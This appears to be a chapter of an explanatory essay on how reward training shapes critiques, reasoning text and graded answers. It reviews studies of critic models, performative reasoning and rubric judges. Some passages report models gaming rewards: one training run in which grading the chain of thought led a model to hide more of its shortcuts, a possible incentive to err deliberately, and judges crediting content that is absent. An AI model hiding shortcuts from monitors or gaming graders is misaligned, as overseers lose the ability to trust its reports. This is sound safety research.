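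When GPT-5 judged the quality of the ICLR reviews, it gave its own an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human ones 3.5. It also gave Llama's reviews 3.5, although Llama's ratings didn't distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. Human reviews beat those of all three models only on conciseness. GPT-5 may have favoured its own style, or rewarded the extra length and detail. A developer who trained a model on these scores would risk teaching it to write reviews seven times as long without raising better concerns.

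### Asking for an expert

Changing the instructions is enough to make criticism look more expert. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. It classified each weakness a reviewer raised by its subject and by how fully the reviewer argued for it. A bare claim scored 1 for argument depth, a claim with evidence scored 2, and a claim with a stated reason linking it to the evidence scored 3. Claims with broader backing or an answer to a counterargument scored 4 or 5.

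For 600 of the papers, Gemma also received "expert" instructions that emphasised the importance of the research, alternative explanations and whether the evidence supported the claims.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, standard instructions | Gemma, expert instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about a paper's ideas, contribution or limitations | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Average argument depth | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
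| Weaknesses of that kind that also gave a reason | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that pointed towards a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert instructions changed the form of the criticism far more than its subject. Gemma gave reasons much more often, but it was only slightly more likely to discuss a paper's ideas or contribution, and its questions offered less guidance on what to revise. Giving reasons is part of good criticism, so some of the change could be a real improvement, but the classification can't show this because it records only whether a reviewer gave a reason, not whether the reason was correct.

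Gemma also classified the reviews, including its own. Its agreement with a human checker on whether a weakness came with a reason was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another model, Qwen3, scored 0.73. Most of the main differences between Gemma's standard reviews and the human ones remained when Yang and colleagues varied which model wrote the reviews and which one classified them.

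None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so none isolates the effect of that training. GPT-4o's four entities per review could come from raters who liked short, polite criticism, or from example answers with a few brief points each. The expert instructions changed Gemma's reviews without any additional training.

Feedback from models can still change how people review. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a system built from language models sent optional suggestions on more than 20,000 reviews. It looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews, which grew by an average of 80 words. Yang and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such feedback can make reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act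 on.

Suggestions were assigned at random, so the trial is better evidence of an effect than any comparison of finished reviews. The extra 80 words are only a sign of engagement, and reviewers who chose to update may have been more conscientious than those who didn't. But a reviewer who replaces "the evaluation is weak" with the name of a missing experiment gives the authors something to act on. The system's task was also easier than reviewing a paper from scratch, because it could flag a vague comment and leave the details to the reviewer, who had read the paper.

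### CriticGPT and its false alarms

Developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, who described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, wanted to help the people who rate code for preference training, who often miss mistakes.

Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. A contractor who planted a bug knows what a good critique should mention. This largely avoids the problem in the earlier worked example, where only one rater in five noticed the roadworks.

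CriticGPT's critiques caught more bugs than people paid to review code, and on code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred them to human-written critiques in 63% of cases. The bug counts are better evidence that the critiques were substantive, because raters could also prefer a critique for its tone or thoroughness.

The critics also nitpicked and sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could make the critiques longer and more thorough by generating many candidates and searching for ones that the reward model scored highly. This caught more real bugs but also produced more false reports. Suppose a cautious critic finds six of ten bugs and makes two false complaints, while a thorough one finds eight bugs and makes eight false complaints. The share of complaints that are correct falls from 75% to 50%. Which critic is more useful depends on how serious the bugs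 are and how long it takes to dismiss a false complaint.

People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. This suggests that reviewers could recognise some false alarms. However, invented bugs could also mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

### Three ways to reward a critic

The contractors could recognise a good critique because they knew where the bug was. A short story or a research report has no planted fault, so a developer needs another way to decide which critiques deserve a reward. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three. In their set-up, one model writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the first model, called the actor, revises the answer. A judge, the open model gpt-oss-120B, then provides one of these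 rewards for the critic:

- **How good the critique reads.** The judge rates the critique without considering what the actor does with it.
- **Whether the revision improves.** The judge compares the revised answer with the original.
- **Both judged together.** The judge sees the whole exchange and considers whether the critic found a real weakness, whether the actor followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. The researchers call this reward TAIScore.

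The joint reward includes something like uptake, since the actor has to build on what the critic wrote.

The researchers trained a critic with each reward, using the small model Qwen3-8B as both critic and actor. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, the actor revised the original answer once for each critique, and GRPO made the critiques with higher rewards more likely. They then tested the critics on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model grades. They also trained the actor on pairs of original and improved answers to see whether this would improve its writing when it had no critic.

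| Critic | Immediate gain from revising | Trained actor, WritingBench | Trained actor, creative texts in HelloBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 | 75.41 | 50.93 |
| Rewarded for how the critique reads | +1.90 | 75.18 | 49.75 |
| Rewarded for the improved revision | +2.11 | 75.63 | 45.14 |
| Rewarded for both together | +2.78 | 75.96 | 53.78 |

Initially, the actor scored 72.33 on WritingBench and 39.14 on the HelloBench texts. The joint reward produced the best critic on both benchmarks and on the three measures of research reports. Of the other two rewards, the one for an improved revision worked slightly better on WritingBench but clearly worse on the creative HelloBench texts.

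The differences on WritingBench are small, and the reported margins of error come from sampling a trained model several times, without repeating the training. Three students compared answers to 50 prompts and preferred the actor trained with the joint reward over the one trained with the large untrained critic, by 35 prompts to 7. They didn't compare it with the actors trained with the other two trained critics, so the finding that the joint reward is best depends on model judges.

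Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows more directly why a good-looking critique isn't enough. They replaced small critics with larger ones while keeping the original answer and the actor the same. A judge consistently rated the larger critics' comments as better, but on average the actor followed them no more closely and its revisions were hardly better. Giving the same critiques to larger actors improved the revisions considerably.

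A critique's value depends partly on which model uses it. A critic trained with Qwen3-8B as its actor raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.63 points after training, while critics trained for two smaller actors raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.75 and 2.29. When the researchers kept retraining the critic as the actor improved, the WritingBench score rose further, to 76.72.

### Credit for a revision the critic did not cause

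An answer can improve on revision even if the critic contributes nothing. When Kim and colleagues had the actor revise without any critique, its score rose by 0.97 points. A generic critique raised it by 1.01, and a critique written for a different answer by 0.55. The critique written for the answer being revised raised it by 2.78, so about a third of that gain would have happened anyway. If the reward depends only on whether the answer improves, a critic can be rewarded for a vague critique when the actor would have improved the answer alone.

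Suppose a model revising the paragraph about the cycle lane accounts for the roadworks in 30% of its revisions without help. The bulleted feedback, which mentions only possible confounding variables, leaves this at 30%. A critique that names the roadworks raises it to 90%. The reward is 1 if the revised paragraph accounts for the roadworks and 0 otherwise.

The specific critique clearly does better on average, so training will favour it if the critic writes it often enough. But suppose it appears in only 1% of the critic's attempts. In a group of four critiques, there is a 96% chance that all four are vague. When they are, the chance that some of the revisions succeed and others fail is:

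1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.75

In three quarters of these groups, training therefore makes some vague critiques more likely and others less likely, although none of them made any difference. Comparing critiques of the same answer removes the average gain from a second attempt, but not the random variation between revisions. This variation mostly cancels out over many examples, so it slows learning more than it favours vague critiques.

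A judge's preferences can give a critic a lasting bias toward generic advice. Advice to "develop the argument in more detail" fits almost any answer and tends to make the revision longer. If the judge prefers longer answers, the critic will repeatedly be rewarded for this advice. The critique will have changed the answer, but the critic won't have found anything wrong with the original.

The joint reward can withhold credit in both cases, provided the judge recognises that the critic never identified the fault. This may be hard to recognise when the critique mentions confounding variables and the revision discusses the roadworks. The verifiers in the rubric experiments often made a similar mistake, accepting a related point in place of the exact one. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore some of the exchanges, and it picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. This shows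 the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but both judges could still be wrong about what caused an improvement.

### Filtering critiques by their results

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, deal with misplaced credit by applying two checks before they use a critique for training. In their method, a weak model criticises a stronger one, which then revises its answer. They keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric rates the critique as relevant and useful:

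keep = (revised answer is correct) × (critique is relevant and useful)

Each check gives a score of 1 or 0, and a critique has to pass both. The researchers added the second check because correctness alone could let through critiques that were vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

Passing both checks doesn't show that the critique improved the answer. The formula doesn't account for whether the original answer was wrong, so a sensible comment on an answer that was already right can pass without improving anything. Comparing the result with a revision made without the critique would be a stronger check, though it would need more computation.

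Before training, Jin and colleagues tested whether weak critics were useful. The strong model, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and its critic has 3.8 billion. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Phi-4 met the requirements 61.6% of the time on its first attempts and 72.1% of the time after criticism and revision. The critics often gave only general directions, such as to check a missing condition, which suggests that vague advice can help a capable model.

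The comparison doesn't include revising without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. A further test separates good critiques from bad ones. The researchers took up to 16 exchanges per question, reused one critique for all the original answers, and counted a question as solved if any of the resulting answers was correct.

| Method | IFEval, solved within 16 attempts | GPQA-Diamond, solved within 16 attempts |
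|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Each answer with its own critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| One critique that had turned a wrong answer right | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| One random critique | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| One critique that had turned a right answer wrong | 88.0% | 83.3% |

The helpful and harmful critiques were available only for questions where such a change had occurred. Even with the harmful critiques, Phi-4 scored about ten points higher on IFEval than it did alone. Most of the improvement on IFEval seems to have come from trying again or from a general reminder to check the instructions, and little from the particular critique. The quality of the critique mattered much more on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

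The gains on GPQA-Diamond call for some caution because it is a multiple-choice test. When sixteen attempts vary more, at least one is more likely to pick the right option, even if the model understands the question no better. On a single attempt, criticism and revision raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### Four outcomes in ReCrit

Criticism can also lead someone to change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) account for this in their reward, although they train the model that receives the criticism, not the critic. The model answers a science question, receives a comment that is hostile, neutral or supportive, and answers again. The comment never reveals the correct answer, and its tone does not indicate whether the first answer was right.

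The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |

Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right the first time. The first never changes its answers. The second corrects 20 wrong answers but also changes 20 right answers to wrong ones. The third is more selective, correcting 15 wrong answers and changing 5 right answers to wrong ones.

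| Model | Right → right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Wrong → wrong | Right at the end | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 32 |
| Changes often | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 22 |
| Changes selectively | 55 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 70 | 40.5 |

A reward for the final answer alone gives the first two models the same score. ReCrit's reward is higher for the one that keeps its answers, because fixing 20 wrong answers doesn't make up for spoiling 20 correct ones. On a question with only two options, a model maximising ReCrit's reward should change its answer only if it is less than about 41% confident in it, compared with 50% under a reward for the final answer alone.

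The distinction made a large difference in training. Xu and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry, biology and earth science questions. After training on final answers alone, it fixed 3.9% of its answers in response to criticism and spoiled 3.7%, so criticism hardly helped. After training with the ReCrit reward and extra weight on the second answer, it fixed 8.1% and spoiled 1.7%. The complete system also uses a separate model to settle on a final answer. It fixed 13.5% and spoiled 4.6%, so this extra step produced part of the headline improvement but also spoiled more answers.

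The comments contained no information about the science, so the model must have found its corrections by reconsidering the question. The experiment shows that training can teach a model when to change its answer, but not that it can learn to use specific criticism.

The reward could also encourage a model to make a mistake on purpose and then appear to respond thoughtfully to criticism, because fixing a wrong answer earns 1.0 while being right both times earns only 0.6. The researchers avoid most of this incentive by applying the training mainly to the second answer. First answers became less accurate on all three subjects in the smaller of their two models, by 1.3 points on average, but not in the larger one. This drop is too small to suggest that the model was making mistakes on purpose.

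The critic experiments moderately support the idea that a judge can prefer a critique that is no more useful, since larger critics wrote comments that were rated higher but led to hardly any extra improvement. This is weaker evidence than showing that graders favour a particular marker when content is fixed. The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether preference training makes critical-sounding language more common, and they give little reason to think that a critique's content must improve less than its language. The critic rewarded only for how its critiques read still led to about twice the improvement of revising alone, but the same critic wasn't tested before training, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the reward.

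## Reasoning text: when written deliberation does no work

Preference training rewards answers that a judge likes, so how the text reads affects the reward. Reasoning models also train on problems with known answers, where the reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct and not on how the reasoning before it reads.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It may show signs of careful thinking, such as weighing each option in turn, breaking off with a "wait" and going back over an earlier step. If models learned to display these signs only to please judges, the signs should be rare in text that no judge was grading.

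In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for *performative reasoning*, where a model is already highly confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly needs recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps. Every question had four options, so the researchers could track the model's answer as a single letter through each text.

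### Finding when the answer is settled

The researchers cut each text off at successive points and tried three ways of predicting the letter the model would finally choose, correct or not.

One way was to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the final letter from these numbers. On MMLU, a probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time, but one that combined information from all the text so far was right 88%.

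They also forced an early answer by cutting off the reasoning partway through and inserting the opening of an answer, so that the model had to give a letter next. The probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point indicate what the model would choose if it stopped there. This is a useful check on the probe, which could in principle have learned to work out some answers itself.

Finally, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the working so far and predicted which option it would reach. It was told not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean towards any option.

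If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the text is lagging behind. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the text. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a whole text, while the reader's rises steadily from 40% to 95%. The gap between the two rates is |0.10 − 0.55| = 0.45. If both rise at the same rate, the gap is zero.

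| Model and questions | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall (MMLU) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall (MMLU) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a very large contrast between recall questions and hard science questions. On recall questions, its answer was usually predictable from the start, and most of the text that followed only revealed that answer to the reader. On hard science questions, all three methods improved together. The researchers had trained the probe on MMLU, and it was less accurate on the science questions, which could have made the gap there look smaller. But forced answers, which don't depend on the probe, gave almost the same result. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on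 hard questions was still about half its gap on easy ones.

The gap can be near zero even when the text leaves something out, because the measure compares rates of improvement, and a text that lagged by the same amount throughout would score zero. On the science questions, the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the reader.

One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

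The gap is good evidence that the text doesn't show an early commitment, but weaker evidence that reviewing the options could never have changed the answer. A student who recognises the right answer at once may still go through the other three in case one is better. The reader was also instructed to treat a review of the options as neutral, so any text that reviews them before choosing will lag.

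Smaller models relied more on their written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues repeated the recall test on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text. The same sentence about needing to recall a term could therefore be real work in a small model but unnecessary in a large one, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text alone.

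### Stopping early

A more practical test is to stop the model once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and take the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how much accuracy a developer will give up. In the paper's detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved half. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

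That last figure casts some doubt on the idea that all reasoning on hard questions is genuine, because removing the later half lowered accuracy only slightly. Still, the later text must have made the difference on a few questions.

### Doubts that accompany uncertainty

The phrases that seem most theatrical, such as "wait" and "I just realized", are some of the best evidence that written reasoning is not just for show. In one example, a question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the text began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and the written answer and the probe's prediction both changed.

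Boppana and colleagues found that this was part of a pattern. They had Gemini mark each point where a text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They concluded that these points occur "almost exclusively" in answers where the probe shows large shifts. If the model had learned to write "wait" only because it looks careful, the word should be just as common when the answer was never in doubt.

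The detailed figures show the same pattern, but more weakly. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. About 2.0% of the steps in these answers were changes of course, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate implies that roughly 85% of its changes of course came in the less confident answers, but those answers also contained over 70% of all the steps. Changes of course were therefore about twice as common per step in the less confident answers, and a confident answer of 50 steps would still contain one on average.

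The true contrast could be larger or smaller than this. The less confident group includes every answer where the probe dipped below 90% at any point, even if it never shifted much, which probably weakens the contrast. But Gemini was told to mark only genuine changes of course, so it may not have counted an idle "wait, let me check that again", which would make the doubts it did count look more sincere.

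The researchers also checked whether the doubts came at the same time as the shifts. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. This didn't hold for its answers to science questions, and in GPT-OSS the doubts sometimes seemed to come before the shifts. The results changed considerably with the number of steps the researchers allowed. Written doubt is therefore a fair sign that a question is hard for the model, but it doesn't reliably show when a shift happens.

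### Second looks that confirm the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models do after they write down an answer. Eight reasoning models each produced 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from five collections. Another model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of these marks in a sample. The text between one such answer and the next counted as a *reflection*.

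More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Depending on the model, text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Confirming an answer can still be useful. Someone who divides the 15 accidents on the cycle lane by six months a second time, and gets 2.5 again, has learned nothing new but would have caught a slip. And when most first answers are right, there is little to correct. A more informative measure is how often a second look corrects a wrong answer. In small models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, the answer after a wrong one was right only about 4–6% of the time, so the second look was of little use as a check.

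Removing the reflections still did some harm. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. Some of the loss may have come from the software that detected answers, which could have stopped the model at an intermediate result.

The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This fits the larger gaps that Boppana and colleagues found on recall questions, since in both studies models wrote more surplus text on questions that required less written reasoning.

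### Why training on reflections still helps

If reflections seldom change anything, cutting them from a model's training examples might do no harm. Kang and colleagues tested this by cutting solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and having the original model finish each one. They then trained two small models on the results. Every training set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one with the least.

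When Qwen3-8B wrote the training solutions, models trained on the most reflective set were on average 4.05 points more accurate at mathematics than models trained on the least reflective set. They also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution after their first answer, but corrections made there accounted for only 0.3 points of the gain. Better first answers accounted for the other 3.75 points.

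Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show a model several ways of approaching the same problem. They did not test this directly, but another of their experiments makes it less likely that the models had learned to correct themselves. They varied the share of training examples in which a reflection fixed a mistake, from none to all. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend, and the models got no better at correcting wrong answers.

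Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Models can learn to write unnecessary deliberation even when no judge rewards them for appearing to deliberate. Boppana and colleagues point out that a reward for right answers tends to keep the reasoning relevant and broadly true, because irrelevant or false steps lead to mistakes. But the same reward gives a model little incentive to be brief or to show when it has settled on an answer. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, in which a correct answer makes all of the text before it more likely, including any part that contributed nothing. A habit of double-checking that helps on hard problems could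 then spread to easy ones, where it doesn't lower the reward.

The separation from preference training isn't complete, however. Boppana and colleagues note that R1's reward combined several parts, and they didn't compare versions of the model trained with different rewards, so judges' tastes may have had some influence on how R1 writes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, so the findings may also apply less well to newer models.

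### Grading what the model writes

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This happened in a run that was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, there would have been 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

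A developer who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved greatly, even though it was taking more shortcuts than before. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the change in wording. This was only one small run, but it shows that grading a model's reasoning can change what the model writes while its behavior stays the same or gets worse.

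A developer who tried to reduce performative reasoning by penalising words like "wait" would face the same risk. The model might stop using the word on easy questions, where it usually serves no purpose, but also on hard ones, where it is a sign that the model is having difficulty. Stopping the text when a probe is confident avoids this problem, because it saves tokens without rewarding the model for omitting signs of uncertainty.

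None of these studies compared graders' choices, so they provide no evidence about whether graders favour the look of deliberation. In Google's run, a reward applied to text made a marker rarer, which is direct but narrow evidence that such rewards change how often a marker appears. The mathematics experiments are evidence against the view that reflective text is only display, since models trained on more reflective text also gave better first answers. Needless deliberation also appears in models trained largely to give correct answers, so finding it in a particular model is weak evidence that judges' preferences caused it.

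## Tests that separate form from contribution

Cutting a model's reasoning short and forcing an answer shows whether the rest of the reasoning would have changed the answer. Tests of finished answers work in a similar way, by changing the answer, the question or the grader and checking what else changes. Two more invented replies to the student who thought the cycle lane had made the street safer will help compare some of these tests.

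> You argue that the new cycle lane made the street safer, because accidents fell from 20 to 15. This is an interesting causal claim, and the evidence for it deserves closer scrutiny.

> Before you compare two totals, check that they cover the same amount of time. If they don't, compare monthly rates instead.

The echo reply repeats the student's details and adds nothing. The standard reply gives advice that would fit thousands of essays, but it is what this student needs. The roadworks reply explains that the 15 accidents happened in only six months, so the monthly rate rose.

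### Deleting the content

A grader that gives credit for a point should withdraw that credit when the point is deleted. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this on 1,000 answers that had earned credit during rubric training. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer. It removed everything that met a particular criterion from one, leaving the general remarks, and removed only general remarks from the other.

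| Judge | Kept the credit without the required content | Kept the credit without general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The last column shows how often a judge changes its verdict because of an edit that shouldn't matter. Deleting the content that supposedly earned the credit changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict only 11 points more often than such an edit did. Some answers may never have contained the required content, but then the original credit was wrong too. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of a point behind when deleting it, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

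In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, someone who has had a stent fitted asks how often they should have follow-up appointments and whether this depends on where they live. One criterion requires the model to ask for the patient's location. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

Suppose a criterion for the cycle lane feedback requires a reason to doubt the comparison between 20 and 15. If we delete that reason, nothing is left of the roadworks reply, and the standard reply loses its point. The echo reply gives no such reason, so any credit it received was unearned.

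GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so giving an answer credit for a criterion it didn't meet can reverse what the model learns. Suppose four answers score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first score includes 0.2 of unearned credit. The first answer is above the average of 0.425, so training makes it more likely. Without that credit, it would score 0.3, below the new average of 0.375, and training would make it less likely.

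Fan and Yoon use deletion only for diagnosis. Running it throughout training would mean rewriting and regrading every answer for every criterion. During training, their judge instead gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion, and the lowest one counts:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is the usual verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. Coverage measures whether the required information is present, and support measures whether the evidence backs that information. A lenient judge might give the echo reply 0.7 for satisfaction, but a coverage score of 0.1 would limit the credit to 0.1. A weakness is that the same judge gives all three scores, so it could overlook the missing content in each of them.

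The full method also rewrites vague criteria and changes their weights during training. Three models trained with it were 6 to 20 points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, a test of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. But for each model, the best of three other training algorithms came within two points of it. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points, which could be chance because each version was trained only once.

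Deletion tests can also raise false alarms when form is part of the content. If a user asks for hikes in order of duration, an editor who removes the formatting may also remove the order. If training rewarded coverage alone, a model could recite every fact a criterion might cover, much as models did in the long medical answers from the earlier rubric experiments. Fan and Yoon try to prevent this by lowering the reward for irrelevant or padded answers.

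### Swapping the input

Another test is to ask whether a reply would fit a different input equally well. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this idea to measure how much a teacher's reply depends on what a student just said. They trained a small language model, BERT, on 259,000 exchanges from maths lessons, online tutoring and telephone conversations. For each exchange, the model learned to distinguish the actual reply from three others drawn at random from the data.

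The measure is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which expresses how different two probability distributions are:

uptake = ln 2 + ½ [ln p(actual reply) + average of ln(1 − p(random reply))]

Here p is the model's probability that a reply is the actual one, given the student's words. If the model can only guess, every p is 0.5 and the score is 0. If it is always certain and right, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. To compare exchanges, the researchers used p for the actual reply.

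To test the measure, three experts rated each of 2,246 exchanges from fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons for how well the teacher followed what the student was saying. The model's scores correlated at 0.54 with the experts' average rating. But the share of the student's words that the teacher repeated correlated almost as well, at 0.52. The experts agreed only moderately with each other.

The model had an advantage when a teacher asked a student to elaborate, as in "Why did we take away 10?" It still missed some subtle cases, such as a teacher who thanked a student for correcting a mistake. It would probably also give a fairly high score to the teacher in the Troy lesson who repeated a student's sentence and moved on.

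Demszky and colleagues then tested whether uptake went with better teaching. The numbers below show how many standard deviations an outcome rose for each standard deviation of uptake:

| Outcome | Trained model | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' rating of maths teaching | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Rating of trainee teachers' feedback in a simulated class | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Satisfaction of students tutored online in writing | 0.069 | 0.008 (not significant) |

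Repetition helps in a classroom, where it lets everyone hear what a student said, but it has little use in written tutoring. All of these associations are weak, and each explains less than 2% of the variation in an outcome.

They are also associations with ratings, and raters may reward visible listening. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) provides some evidence on learning. Teachers with more uptake tended to have higher value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' test results, but the coefficient was again small (0.12). Being on task had only a marginally significant link with those scores, which broadly agrees with what Nystrand and Gamoran found in English classes.

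The swap test needs few resources once the model exists. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, although collecting the expert ratings took six months. The result depends heavily on which input the tester swaps in. Suppose another student claims that a library's new café increased its loans. The echo reply mentions a cycle lane and accidents, so it wouldn't make sense there and passes. The standard reply fits the library essay and fails, although it is good advice. This is a serious false alarm, because the test would also fail a doctor who gives the same correct answer to every patient with the same symptoms.

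A smaller change is enough to detect the echo reply. If the cycle lane paragraph no longer mentions roadworks, the echo reply fits as well as before, but the roadworks reply becomes wrong. Fan and Yoon's training includes pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, and they grade each answer against a rubric for its own prompt. The standard reply fits both paragraphs, so even the smaller swap doesn't separate sound general advice from empty remarks.

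*Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) describes a later project in which Demszky's group used the tool for its intended purpose, giving teachers feedback, in an online programming course. Teachers who saw their uptake scores took up students' contributions more. But a language model trained to maximise the same score would probably learn to write the echo reply, because repeating the user's details is the easiest way to make a reply recognisable.

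### What a reader can do afterwards

The most direct test is to give each reply to several students and compare their next drafts. Some students would notice the roadworks without help, so the comparison also needs a group that gets no reply. These are the likely outcomes for the three replies:

| Question | Echo reply | Standard reply | Roadworks reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a point that someone could delete? | No | Yes | Yes |
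| Would it fit the essay about the library? | No | Yes | No |
| Would it fit the same paragraph without the roadworks? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would the next draft improve? | No | Probably | Yes |

The standard reply helps only if the student remembers the closure when checking the two periods. A student who thinks "a year and a year, fine" will leave the paragraph unchanged. The use test therefore depends on the student as well as the reply. It can also give a false alarm when a student ignores good advice or already knows it.

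Fan and Yoon use a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in place of the student. It reads an answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts that the answer should contain. They kept only questions that this reader couldn't answer without the text. The reader's results also count towards the reward, so a policy gets a higher reward when its answers contain information that the reader can find.

After this training, the reader answered 35–37% of the questions on HealthBench-Hard correctly, about three to four points more than after ordinary GRPO. Some improvement is unsurprising because the training rewards it. The low score suggests that much of the information was still missing, or that a very small model couldn't find it. The test also rewards stating facts in a form that the reader can match to an option, which is different from helping someone understand them.

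A model rewarded for improving a student's next draft might write the draft for them, since that is the surest way to improve it. A teacher could guard against this by asking the student to assess a different before-and-after claim a week later, but the reward would then be slow and expensive.

### Giving the wrong answer the better style

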